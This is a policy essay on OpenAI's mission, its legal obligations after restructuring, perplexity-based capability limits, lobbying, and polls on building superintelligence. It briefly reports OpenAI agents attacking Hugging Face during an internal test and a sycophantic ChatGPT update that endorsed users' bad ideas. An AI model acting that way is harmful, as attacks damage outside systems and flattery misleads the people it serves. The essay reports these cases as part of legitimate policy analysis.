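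The mission statement in OpenAI's tax filings changed more often. American non-profits describe their mission to the tax authorities every year, and OpenAI's filing for 2022 added the word "safely", making the mission to build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity". The filing for 2024, which became public a few weeks after the restructuring of October 2025, cut the description to the Charter's single sentence. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) notes that the description no longer mentions safety. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) links this change, the best known, to the restructuring.

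"Safely" had been in the description for only two years, and OpenAI had used the replacement sentence in public since 2018, although the timing of the change looks bad. The same edit removed the word "build". A non-profit has more room to stop if its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone than if its mission is to build AI safely, because it can postpone building AI under the second mission but can hardly abandon it.

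### What binds the company

OpenAI's legal obligations come mainly from Delaware's law on public benefit corporations and from the terms on which two state attorneys general allowed its restructuring. Its Charter and tax filings contain little that anyone can enforce.

Under Delaware law, the directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. For OpenAI, that benefit is its mission. Courts give directors wide freedom in this balancing and will uphold an informed decision by directors with no personal stake unless nobody of sound judgement would approve it.

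Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company can sue over the balance. Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* puts OpenAI's valuation in March 2026 at $852 billion, so a 2% stake would have been worth about $17 billion. Once a company lists its shares on a stock exchange, a stake worth $2 million is enough. A listing would therefore let many more investors sue to hold OpenAI to its mission, though most would presumably care more about profit.

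The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities, and either could have sued to stop the restructuring. Delaware's conditions were more specific. On questions of safety and security, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. The non-profit foundation keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, although it now owns less than a quarter of the shares. The foundation's safety and security committee can order the company to halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. OpenAI must also notify Delaware before making significant changes to its governance. California obtained commitments on safety and the use of charitable assets, and a promise that OpenAI would stay in the state.

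These conditions make a voluntary delay easier to defend. If the directors postponed a model because they thought it unsafe, an investor could not complain that they had given too little weight to profit. But directors who wanted to go ahead could present a commercial reason as one based on the mission. OpenAI wrote in the Charter that it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AGI affects society. On that view, falling behind a careless rival harms humanity as well as the shareholders, and a court would struggle to tell which harm had motivated the directors.

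The safety committee's power also has gaps. Delaware's terms mention halting releases, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July did so during an internal test. At the time of the restructuring, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, and people are unlikely to overrule a decision they have just approved in another role. Delaware gave the foundation a year to have at least two directors who were not on the company's board.

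In February 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* described another protection, a cap on shareholders' returns meant to remove the incentive to make unlimited money by deploying something "potentially catastrophically dangerous". The restructuring replaced the capped returns with ordinary shares, whose value has no upper limit. The other protection in the 2023 passage was the Charter's promise to assist a rival.

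### What Musk v. OpenAI settled

A lawsuit by Elon Musk seemed likely to test the mission in court. Musk helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years. In 2024 he sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI, alleging that they had "stolen a charity" by moving to a structure with a for-profit arm. He wanted more than $130 billion paid to the non-profit, Altman and Brockman removed, and the restructuring undone.

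After a three-week trial in Oakland, a jury of nine decided on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. California allows three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Gold and Delouya (2026) report in *Musk loses case against OpenAI* that the jury found Musk had known as early as 2021 of the conduct he complained about. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its findings and said she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot.

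The case did not settle whether OpenAI had kept to its mission. The first question on the verdict form was whether Musk had missed the deadline to sue. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language legal analysis, explains that a "yes" meant the jurors could skip the questions about whether OpenAI had broken its charitable trust. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt said afterwards that the organisation "has been and will continue to be faithful" to its mission. Musk said that the court had ruled only on "a calendar technicality", according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk was right that nobody had ruled on the merits, but the lack of a ruling supports neither his claim that Altman and Brockman stole a charity nor Savitt's claim.

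The trial produced some evidence on the restructuring. CBS News reports that Daniel Hemel, who teaches law at New York University, and Harvard's John Coates defended the for-profit arm in court on the grounds that it had made the non-profit much richer. That is a reasonable answer to an accusation of theft, but it is little evidence of whether humanity is better off, which is what the mission is about.

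Musk said he would appeal. According to Mondaq, he asked for a separate final judgment so he could appeal before the rest of the case ended, but the court had not granted one as of Mondaq's latest account. His remaining claims mostly concern competition, OpenAI has filed counterclaims, and the judge has appointed a mediator. Tom's Hardware reports that the judge thought an appeal would be difficult because the jury had decided a question of fact.

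Even a complete victory for Musk would not have settled whether OpenAI has to build AGI. He objected to who controlled the work and who profited from it, and his own company, xAI, is also trying to build AGI. A non-profit with an extra $130 billion could have built it just as fast.

### What OpenAI has said about delay

For years, OpenAI has supported slowing AI development under some conditions. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, wrote that AI could conceivably exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years. They suggested that developers might agree to limit how much the most advanced AI could improve each year. They also expected the world to eventually need an international authority to inspect the largest projects, as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites.

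They wrote that people around the world should "democratically decide on the bounds and defaults for AI systems", though they admitted they did not yet know how to arrange this. They also argued that stopping superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult", because its benefits are enormous, building it gets cheaper every year, and a growing number of organisations are trying. They said stopping them all would take something like global surveillance, which might still fail.

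Those are good reasons to think a ban would be difficult, but they don't show that it would be risky. The danger presumably comes from the surveillance itself, or from a less careful developer carrying on in secret, but the authors did not explain either. The objection also applies to their own proposals, though perhaps less strongly. An agreed limit on annual progress would also need inspectors who could find hidden projects, but it might be easier to enforce than a ban because companies that can still make some progress have less reason to cheat.

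Das (2025) reports in *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI* that by November 2025, OpenAI wanted research to inform global decisions, such as whether to slow development so that people could study systems capable of recursive self-improvement. The company also said that nobody should deploy superintelligence without being able to align and control it.

Altman and Brockman went further on 30 November 2026. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and argued that even perfect alignment might not be enough, because something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control." This is a substantial change, because if alignment were the only problem, developers could drop all limits once they had solved it. On the new view, some limit would remain, and it would rise as people became more capable.

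The first test they propose is monitorability, or whether people can tell what a model is doing and why. They leave society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. On X, Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" and said it was not a natural position for him, according to NDTV Profit. The promise never to build superintelligence on the wrong terms is voluntary, and OpenAI would decide whether a given way of building it gave up human control.

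### Perplexity as a speedometer

To set limits, developers need to measure how capable a model is. OpenAI prefers to start with perplexity, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed eight days earlier in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

A language model reads a text one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Perplexity depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. For a text of N tokens, the calculation is

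L = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

perplexity = e^L

where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first correct token, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on. If a model gives one correct token a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8, L is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4. The model is then as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. L is called the log-perplexity or the cross-entropy loss, and lower is better.

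OpenAI has published log-perplexities for its models going back to GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT. The table converts some of them, assuming natural logarithms as above. The last column shows the geometric mean of the probabilities that each model assigned to the correct tokens.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
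| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.27 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began to produce major new mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% |

Only about ten percentage points separate the scores of the model behind the first ChatGPT and one that does original mathematics. Pachocki concedes that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score, and he doesn't know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. Developers may be able to use perplexity to predict that a model's abilities are about to change, but not to predict which abilities will appear.

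A perplexity limit does have an advantage over the computing threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill, because it would not need revising each time developers became more efficient. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus made this point in a personal capacity. Developers can also forecast a model's perplexity, so a regulator could ask for a forecast before a large training run began. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing.

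Comparing different companies' models is harder, partly because the companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-byte passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If one company splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their models have log-perplexities of 0.80 and 1.00, and the second looks worse than GPT-3.5. Measuring bits per byte solves this, because both models then score 0.29.

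Scores also depend on the choice of text. OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, which outsiders cannot see, and code is easier to predict than most prose. A company that trained on more code would do better on that test without improving at anything else. Microsoft's score is comparable only because OpenAI let it use the same test text and both companies split text the same way. A shared limit would need a common test that no developer had trained on and an independent party to keep it secret.

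A greater weakness is that perplexity measures only pretraining. Letting a model reason step by step before it answers makes it far more capable without improving its perplexity, as Pachocki acknowledges. The newsletter writer thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same perplexity, though they were released almost three years apart. If developers had agreed in 2023 to keep perplexity from falling more than slightly below GPT-4's, they could still have made most of the progress that OpenAI made up to late 2025. OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, and this evidence suggests that those evaluations would have to detect much of the gain in capability.

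Equal improvements in the score may not be equally important either. No model can reach zero, because some of any text is unpredictable, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. Pachocki expects that near this minimum, small improvements in perplexity will correspond to larger increases in intelligence. Limits set at equal intervals of the score could therefore allow larger and larger increases in ability.

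OpenAI has not proposed a specific limit. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki set no initial limit or date, and neither did Altman or Brockman. They also named no penalty for developers that exceeded a limit and no one to enforce it. Altman has suggested that discussing perplexity could further the goals of the White House Accord, which is voluntary. Companies that agreed among themselves to hold back better products might also face an antitrust challenge, a problem Congress could remove by writing the limits into law.

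Publishing the scores still had some value. Competitors can see where OpenAI stands, and Kokotajlo, usually a critic of the company, thanked it for releasing more than Anthropic had.

### Lobbying and political money

OpenAI has endorsed regulation in general more readily than particular bills that would bind it. In May 2023, Altman asked the Senate to create an agency that would license the most capable models. In August 2024, OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans and be able to shut the models down. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to the bill's author that the bill could slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state, and that the federal government should set the rules on such risks. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

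It is reasonable to prefer federal rules, since 50 different state laws would be expensive to follow. But in its next major proposal, in March 2025, OpenAI suggested that the Trump administration shield AI companies from state laws and rely on a voluntary partnership between industry and government instead of binding federal rules. In May, Altman, who had asked for licences two years earlier, told senators that requiring government approval before companies could release models would be "disastrous" for American leadership.

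OpenAI was more accommodating once weaker state bills had become law. In August 2025, it asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had already signed up to comparable federal or European ones. After he signed SB 53 in September, OpenAI welcomed the law as a step towards consistency with federal policy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small advocacy group that had backed the bill, complained that OpenAI had sent a deputy sheriff to his home with a subpoena for his private messages about the bill. Kwon replied that Encode had supported Musk in his lawsuit and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the group. Encode said that it was not funded by Musk.

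OpenAI spent about $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before. In 2025, Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million, about 14 times OpenAI's 2024 lobbying spending, to MAGA Inc., President Trump's main super PAC (a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). The Brockmans also helped to fund Leading the Future, a super PAC that started in August 2025 with over $100 million in commitments and opposes candidates who favour strict state regulation of AI.

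Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, as its first target. OpenAI expressed support for that law when the governor signed a softened version. Brockman told *Wired* that his political giving served the mission of making AI benefit humanity. He may well believe it, and someone can consistently want limits on superintelligence while opposing a patchwork of state laws. But his donations fund opposition to some of the politicians most likely to write binding limits of any kind. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* notes that a boycott campaign called QuitGPT criticises OpenAI's close ties to American politics.

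On 9 September 2026, OpenAI returned to something like its 2023 position by calling for mandatory national AI safety rules. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reported the change six days after Sanders and Casar announced their bill and less than two months after OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The attack gave the company a sincere reason to change its mind, but the company also had a tactical reason, because moderate federal rules could displace state laws and make a ban seem unnecessary. The new Congress will better test OpenAI's commitment, because the company will have to decide whether to support particular bills that carry penalties.

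### Whether the mission requires OpenAI to build AGI

The mission sentence has two plausible readings. It may be conditional, requiring OpenAI to ensure that everyone benefits if AGI exists. OpenAI would then not fail its mission if AGI were never built, just as an official assigned to ensure that a new dam benefits every village downstream does not fail if the government decides against the dam. Or the sentence may promise a result, which would require somebody to build AGI and people to receive its benefits.

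The Charter rules out the strongest version of the second reading. It says that OpenAI will try to build AGI directly, but will also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others to do so. OpenAI therefore need not build AGI itself, though it evidently expected that somebody would. Before the 2025 restructuring, the non-profit's certificate of incorporation gave its purpose as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, "including by conducting and/or funding artificial intelligence research". Research into how to control AGI would fit that wording even if no one ever built AGI.

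In *Our principles*, by contrast, Altman wrote that OpenAI wants as many people as possible to have "truly general AI", which requires somebody to build it. But he stated the mission separately, in the usual words, and a chief executive's account of the company's goals doesn't change its legal purpose.

The November statement fits the conditional reading better. If the mission required OpenAI to build superintelligence, Altman and Brockman would have been announcing that they might abandon the mission. They made no such promise about AGI, but the mission gives no reason to treat AGI differently. Directors who thought AGI unsafe could refuse to build it without breaching the mission, and Delaware's terms would bar them from putting profit first.

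The text therefore requires OpenAI only to ensure that AGI benefits people if somebody builds it. A delay is compatible with either reading, because people can still receive the benefits later, but a permanent prohibition is compatible only with this conditional reading.

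## Arguments over whether the mission and public wishes conflict

OpenAI's mission permits delay, but the company keeps building more capable models while most Americans tell pollsters they want superhuman AI held back. The Future of Life Institute concluded from its 2025 survey that there is a "clear disconnect" between the stated aims of leading AI companies and what Americans want. PC Gamer compared the 2023 poll with OpenAI's mission and judged that the message was "lost on US voters". Mind Matters' *New Poll Says Most People Don’t Want “Super AI”* (2023) drew on a Vox article by Sigal Samuel, who criticised the belief that technological progress can solve every problem, including moral ones.

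Set out in full, the charge is:

1. OpenAI says that it acts for all of humanity.
2. Many of the people pollsters ask don't want anyone to build superhuman AI, or don't want it yet.
3. Building something that people don't want is not acting for them.
4. So when OpenAI builds it, OpenAI is not acting for humanity.

### Benefit and authority

The first claim slightly overstates the mission, which is to benefit humanity, not to follow its instructions. The Charter's line about a "fiduciary duty" to humanity comes closer to requiring obedience, but some fiduciaries have more discretion than others. A lawyer must generally follow a client's lawful instructions, while a trustee who manages a family's money can refuse a request she thinks unwise. OpenAI's language suits a trustee better. However, somebody appoints a trustee and a court can remove her, whereas humanity did not appoint OpenAI and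 cannot dismiss it.

Most Americans do not want superintelligent AI built yet. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of US voters opposed companies building it. Only about three in ten adults would rule it out for ever, so the public's disagreement with OpenAI is mostly about timing and conditions, and partly about who decides. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should determine the course of advanced AI, international scientific organisations came first and national government agencies a close second.

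The argument goes wrong in its third claim, which treats benefiting people as the same as having their authority. Voters in many American towns rejected fluoride in their water in the 1950s and 1960s, although it reduces tooth decay. A council that added it anyway would have benefited people who had refused it. A company can also follow people's wishes and harm them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. The company had given more weight to users' thumbs-up ratings, and users had liked the new version in tests.

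A poll cannot show that OpenAI fails to act for people if acting for them means benefiting them. The charge is correct if acting for people means having their authority, which OpenAI lacks, but its mission never included a claim to that authority. OpenAI could therefore achieve its mission and still have had no right to try. Whether it needs such a right depends on what it is doing to people who object.

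### Paternalism, risk and the right to decide

One answer is that OpenAI treats the public paternalistically. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to compel him. The charge against OpenAI fits Seana Shiffrin's broad account of paternalism better than Gerald Dworkin's widely used definition. In *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation* (2000), Shiffrin counts it as paternalism to substitute your own judgement for someone else's on a matter that is properly theirs, and whether to create something that might end human control is arguably a matter for everyone. Dworkin defines paternalism as interfering with someone's liberty, without their consent, for their own good. OpenAI lacks the public's consent to build AGI, but it doesn't obviously restrict anyone's liberty, and it also acts for profit.

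Still, the main complaint is surely that OpenAI might get people killed, which would be objectionable even if the company had no opinion about what is good for them. Sven Ove Hansson's *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) starts from the idea that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others. Taken literally, that would forbid driving, since no motorist has the consent of every pedestrian. Hansson therefore allows a risk if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Pedestrians, for example, accept some danger from cars and get ambulances and deliveries in return.

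AGI might meet that standard if its benefits reached everyone who bore the risk. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) say they want to give everyone on Earth a personal AGI, but this is a company's aim that no one could enforce. Under Hansson's test, it also matters whether the system is fair now, when a few companies choose the level of risk and the people exposed have no say.

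A ban would also impose a choice on people who disagree with it. A patient who refuses an operation decides only for herself, but if a majority prohibits AGI, people who would gladly have taken the risk lose any cures it might have led to. No one can choose alone whether to live in a world with AGI, so asking each person for consent cannot settle the matter, and the decision has to be made by some collective procedure.

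OpenAI might answer that it knows more about AI than the public does. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund replies to experts, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Joseph Raz is more sympathetic to them, arguing in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an authority is legitimate if people do better by following it than by relying on their own judgement. But he makes an exception for matters where deciding for yourself is more important than deciding well, and AGI may be one. His test also requires experts whom outsiders can recognise as reliable, and AI researchers disagree so much about the danger that the public can't know whom to follow.

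A better defence of the company is that inventors don't normally need public approval. But the law makes exceptions for dangerous products, requiring drug companies and reactor operators to show that theirs are acceptably safe. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) proposes the same burden of proof for AGI. It objects that alignment researchers usually assume somebody should build AGI and ask only how to do so safely. The paper's premise that general intelligence may be bad for a species' long-term survival is speculative, but the burden of proof follows from the size of the possible harm and doesn't depend on that premise. The burden also doesn't imply a ban, as the paper accepts, because a developer that met it could go ahead.

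*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) makes a related complaint about how AGI companies present themselves. It compares two essays on the future of AGI, one of them by Amodei, and finds that both treat the company as indispensable without mentioning its investors or competitors. It says the essays treat every risk as "a speed bump rather than a stop sign". That criticism was fair in February 2026, but in November Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control. Their statement does describe a condition under which OpenAI would stop, though only OpenAI can invoke it.

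### Opinion outside the United States

Americans make up about 4% of humanity and are unusually pessimistic about AI. In 34 of the 37 countries that Gallup polled with Microsoft, more adults felt positive about AI than negative (Chalfant, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, 2026). More than 90% of people in China and Vietnam thought that AI would mostly make daily life better (Cave, *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds*). In the United States, only 36% saw it as mostly helpful. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (Ipsos, 2026) also found that people in Asia and Latin America were more positive than those in Europe and North America. In a separate poll of 15 countries, Nigerians were the most optimistic, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil (Zhang and Johnson, *AI becomes a top global concern*).

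These results refute the claim that humanity has refused AGI, but they are poor evidence that humanity wants it. Gallup asked about AI in general, and someone may welcome a translation app but dread superintelligence. Gallup also counted curiosity as a positive feeling. On average, 72% of respondents felt curious, happy or excited, and 41% felt worried, sad or angry. Those figures add up to 113%, so at least 13% had both positive and negative feelings.

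Responses are more negative when a survey asks people to weigh their concern about AI against their excitement. Pew Research Center (2025) found that a median of 34% across 25 countries were more concerned than excited, which was larger than the share who were more excited. Comparisons between countries are also uncertain. Lau and Nugroho, in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, warn that a question people easily understand in one country may confuse them in another. In the median country of Gallup's survey, 57% had never tried AI.

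Politico's question about a pause is more relevant. Its pollster, Public First, put it to more than 2,000 people in each of six countries in mid-September. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that more people favoured a pause (45% to 51%) than going on (31% to 40%) in all six. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that in several of the countries, most people would accept falling behind others in AI for the sake of safety.

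However, all six countries (the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain) are rich and Western. Asking the same question in India, Nigeria and China would show much more about what humanity wants. People there may be more worried about AI than the Gallup figures suggest, since many respondents in the 15-country poll named AI "taking control" as a major source of anxiety.

### Whether informed people would change their minds

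Most people haven't thought hard about superintelligence, and their views on it might change if they learned more. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) offers some evidence of this: teams that OpenAI paid to consult the public about chatbots found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next.

Unstable opinions weaken a claim that the public has consented as much as a claim that it has refused. A company that says people would agree if they understood AI better is relying on hypothetical consent. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wrote in 1973 that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all", because imagining that someone would have agreed doesn't bind them. Hypothetical consent can still be a reason to think a policy is good for people. Even that reason is in doubt here, because the Americans who knew most about AI in the Future of Life Institute's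 survey were more worried about extinction, although the survey's knowledge test partly measured worry.

If people may change their minds, that is also a reason to prefer the choice they can undo. Congress can lift a pause once voters have learned more, but people may never regain control of a superintelligence once they lose it. Lifting the pause would, however, come too late for anyone who died during it of something AGI could have cured.

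### Whether using ChatGPT amounts to consent

Hundreds of millions of people use AI products, many of them every day, and some pay for them. Economists often trust what people do more than what they tell pollsters. On that view, people's use of AI shows that they want it, and the surveys record only unease.

But people consent to particular things. Someone who buys electricity from a nuclear power station has not agreed to nuclear weapons, even if the same industry makes both. A person who asks ChatGPT to rewrite an email accepts a tool whose behaviour she can judge and which she can stop using. She can't judge a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet, and it would affect her even if she never used it.

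Someone's use of ChatGPT doesn't show that they would rather have both ChatGPT and superintelligence than neither. Suppose 500 million people use ChatGPT, and all of them would give it up to prevent superintelligence. Anyone who quits alone loses a useful product, while OpenAI loses only one of its 500 million users, so all of them may sensibly keep using it. Voting for a law is different because the law would bind everyone at once. People can therefore use AI and support a ban without being hypocrites.

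Many people who use AI also worry about it. Cave reports that 23% of Americans use AI daily and that 68% of those users are worried about it, so about 16% of Americans do both. Daily users are less worried than occasional users (80%) or people who have never tried AI (74%), which gives the argument from use a little support. Experience with AI may reassure people, or frightened people may avoid it.

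Some users also have little choice, because an employer or a school expects them to use AI. David Hume made a similar objection in 1748 to the theory that people consent to a government by living under it. He compared such people to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. The Future of Life Institute found that around half of Americans expect companies to develop advanced AI quickly and with minimal safeguards. A worker who expects this may learn to use AI out of prudence, without approving of the direction of its development.

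Finally, users cannot consent for anyone else. Nearly a third of Americans have never tried AI, and a superintelligence would affect them too. Widespread use does show that people find today's tools worth having, which is a good argument against a law that would withdraw ChatGPT but a weak one against a law that would stop its most capable successors.

### Future people and rival developers

Most of the people who could benefit from AGI haven't been born, so polls can't include them. This leaves a gap in the argument from public refusal, because voters often neglect later generations. But it is mainly an objection to a permanent ban, since people born after a temporary delay could still get AGI.

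It is also hard to identify a future person whom a delay would wrong. Derek Parfit pointed out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that large policies change when people meet and have children, and so change who is born. Most people born after a delay would not have existed without it, so they can hardly complain of it. It is hard to say which future person a reckless developer wrongs for the same reason. Parfit concluded that ethics has to consider how well future lives go, whoever lives them. On that basis, future people's interests favour whatever makes a safe AGI most likely eventually, which may well include waiting. OpenAI has no special standing to represent future people, since its investors also expect returns in their own lifetimes.

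In 2023, OpenAI explained that it was building superintelligence partly because it expected a much better world and partly because rivals would build it anyway. Neither reason refers to anyone's permission, and the claim about rivals concerns consequences, not OpenAI's authority to build AGI. If AGI is coming regardless, people might well prefer a careful developer to a careless one, but OpenAI would have to ask them. The claim about rivals is also a reason for OpenAI to seek a law that binds its American rivals too.

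*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that stories about AGI's extreme dangers help to justify leaving control of it to a few. A company that says AGI is deadly and inevitable, and that the company should therefore control it, can be suspected of using its warnings this way. The warnings could still be true, and some of the people who issue them want no company to build AGI.

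### What OpenAI has asked the public

OpenAI has consulted the public several times. In May 2023, it said that people should democratically decide the limits of AI systems, and three days later it offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in how to do that. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) lists eight suggested questions, none of them about whether anyone should build AGI. They include how far an assistant should adapt to a user's tastes, whether it may give medical advice, and whom an image generator should depict when someone asks for "a CEO".

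Teams could write their own questions, but OpenAI openly limited the grants to how models behave, because it could change a model's behaviour and test the result. It said the experiments would not bind the company and were meant to complement government regulation. Some teams found that people they recruited online were more optimistic about AI than others, so a consultation of volunteers could easily understate opposition.

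A member of the public did once raise the larger question. In June 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked 1,000 Americans what mattered most to them in making AI safe. OpenAI had agreed to consider the results and respond. Participants compared pairs of statements and could add their own. One wrote that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL". Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) cites this as an example of the statements moderators removed because they could not act on them.

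The decision was defensible, because the organisers had set that rule in advance and wanted ideas for testing language models, but it meant that nobody could vote on the statement. It might have done well or badly. Participants had written all five of the most popular statements, and the least popular of the 136 called for getting rid of regulations and letting AI "run wild".

Later consultations reached more people but didn't cover a broader range of subjects. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with about 1,000 people on its rules for model behaviour. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of a set of prompts that OpenAI had chosen. They agreed about 80% of the time with an AI model that ranked the answers by OpenAI's existing rules. Staff adopted some of the changes that the disagreements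 suggested and rejected others. OpenAI acknowledged that a process this automated might not confer enough legitimacy.

In 2026, OpenAI asked for comments on economic policy and received more than 400 before it closed the inbox. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) invites people to choose among its ideas "through the democratic process", but it assumes that "we move toward superintelligence". Altman and Pachocki write that AI researchers will help people through the transition to a world after AGI, "so that we collectively decide the path toward the future". That decision would come after AGI already existed. But they also want an international body that could slow frontier development, which would give governments some say earlier.

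Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, in *Democratising AI* (2023), distinguish between democratising AI's use, development, profits and governance. OpenAI has done a great deal to spread the use of AI and has experimented with letting people influence how its models behave. It did not use any of these programmes to ask the public whether or when to build AGI.

### What a vote in Congress would add

An elected legislature can decide on the public's behalf whether to accept the risk of building AGI, and can make that decision binding. If Congress prohibited AGI, OpenAI's rivals in the United States would have to obey too. If it instead let developers proceed under stated conditions, OpenAI would have an authority to build AGI that it could not get by consulting the public itself. Voters who disliked either decision could replace the legislators who made it. Building AGI is currently legal in the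 United States because Congress has not acted, not because it has considered the risk and accepted it for the public.

Congress may misjudge what voters want, though. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes surveyed senior congressional staff for *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019) and found that they systematically misjudged their constituents' opinions. Staff who relied more on business and conservative groups for information made larger errors. AI companies and their executives now spend heavily on politics, so staff could misjudge opinion on AI in the same way. Legislators might also overestimate support for restrictions by mistaking a majority for slowing down for a majority for a ban. Elections will not reliably correct either mistake while few people base their vote on AI, and Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026)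 reports that Americans have little confidence in either party to manage it.

Congress also cannot speak for the 96% of humanity outside the United States. Many political philosophers hold that everyone a decision affects should have some say in it, an idea Robert Goodin examines in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). A US ban could deny Nigerians a technology that many of them seem to welcome, while allowing it could expose them to a risk of catastrophe they never accepted. People abroad have little reason to trust Congress with that power. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) found that more people trust their own country and the European Union to regulate AI than trust the United States or China.

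This counts more heavily against a permanent ban than against a pause, during which other governments could negotiate. It does not justify leaving the decision to OpenAI, which represents fewer people than Congress does. In 2023, OpenAI wrote that no single "individual, company, or even country" should dictate the rules for AI behaviour.

Congress could reduce the risk of misreading voters by commissioning a citizens' assembly, a randomly selected group that hears evidence and then votes. Ireland convened one with 99 members in 2016 to consider its constitutional ban on abortion, among other subjects. The assembly recommended changing the ban, and about 66% of voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum. The United States has no national referendums, so an American assembly could only advise. But Congress could ask it the question that OpenAI's programmes left out, and invite people from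 other countries to give evidence.
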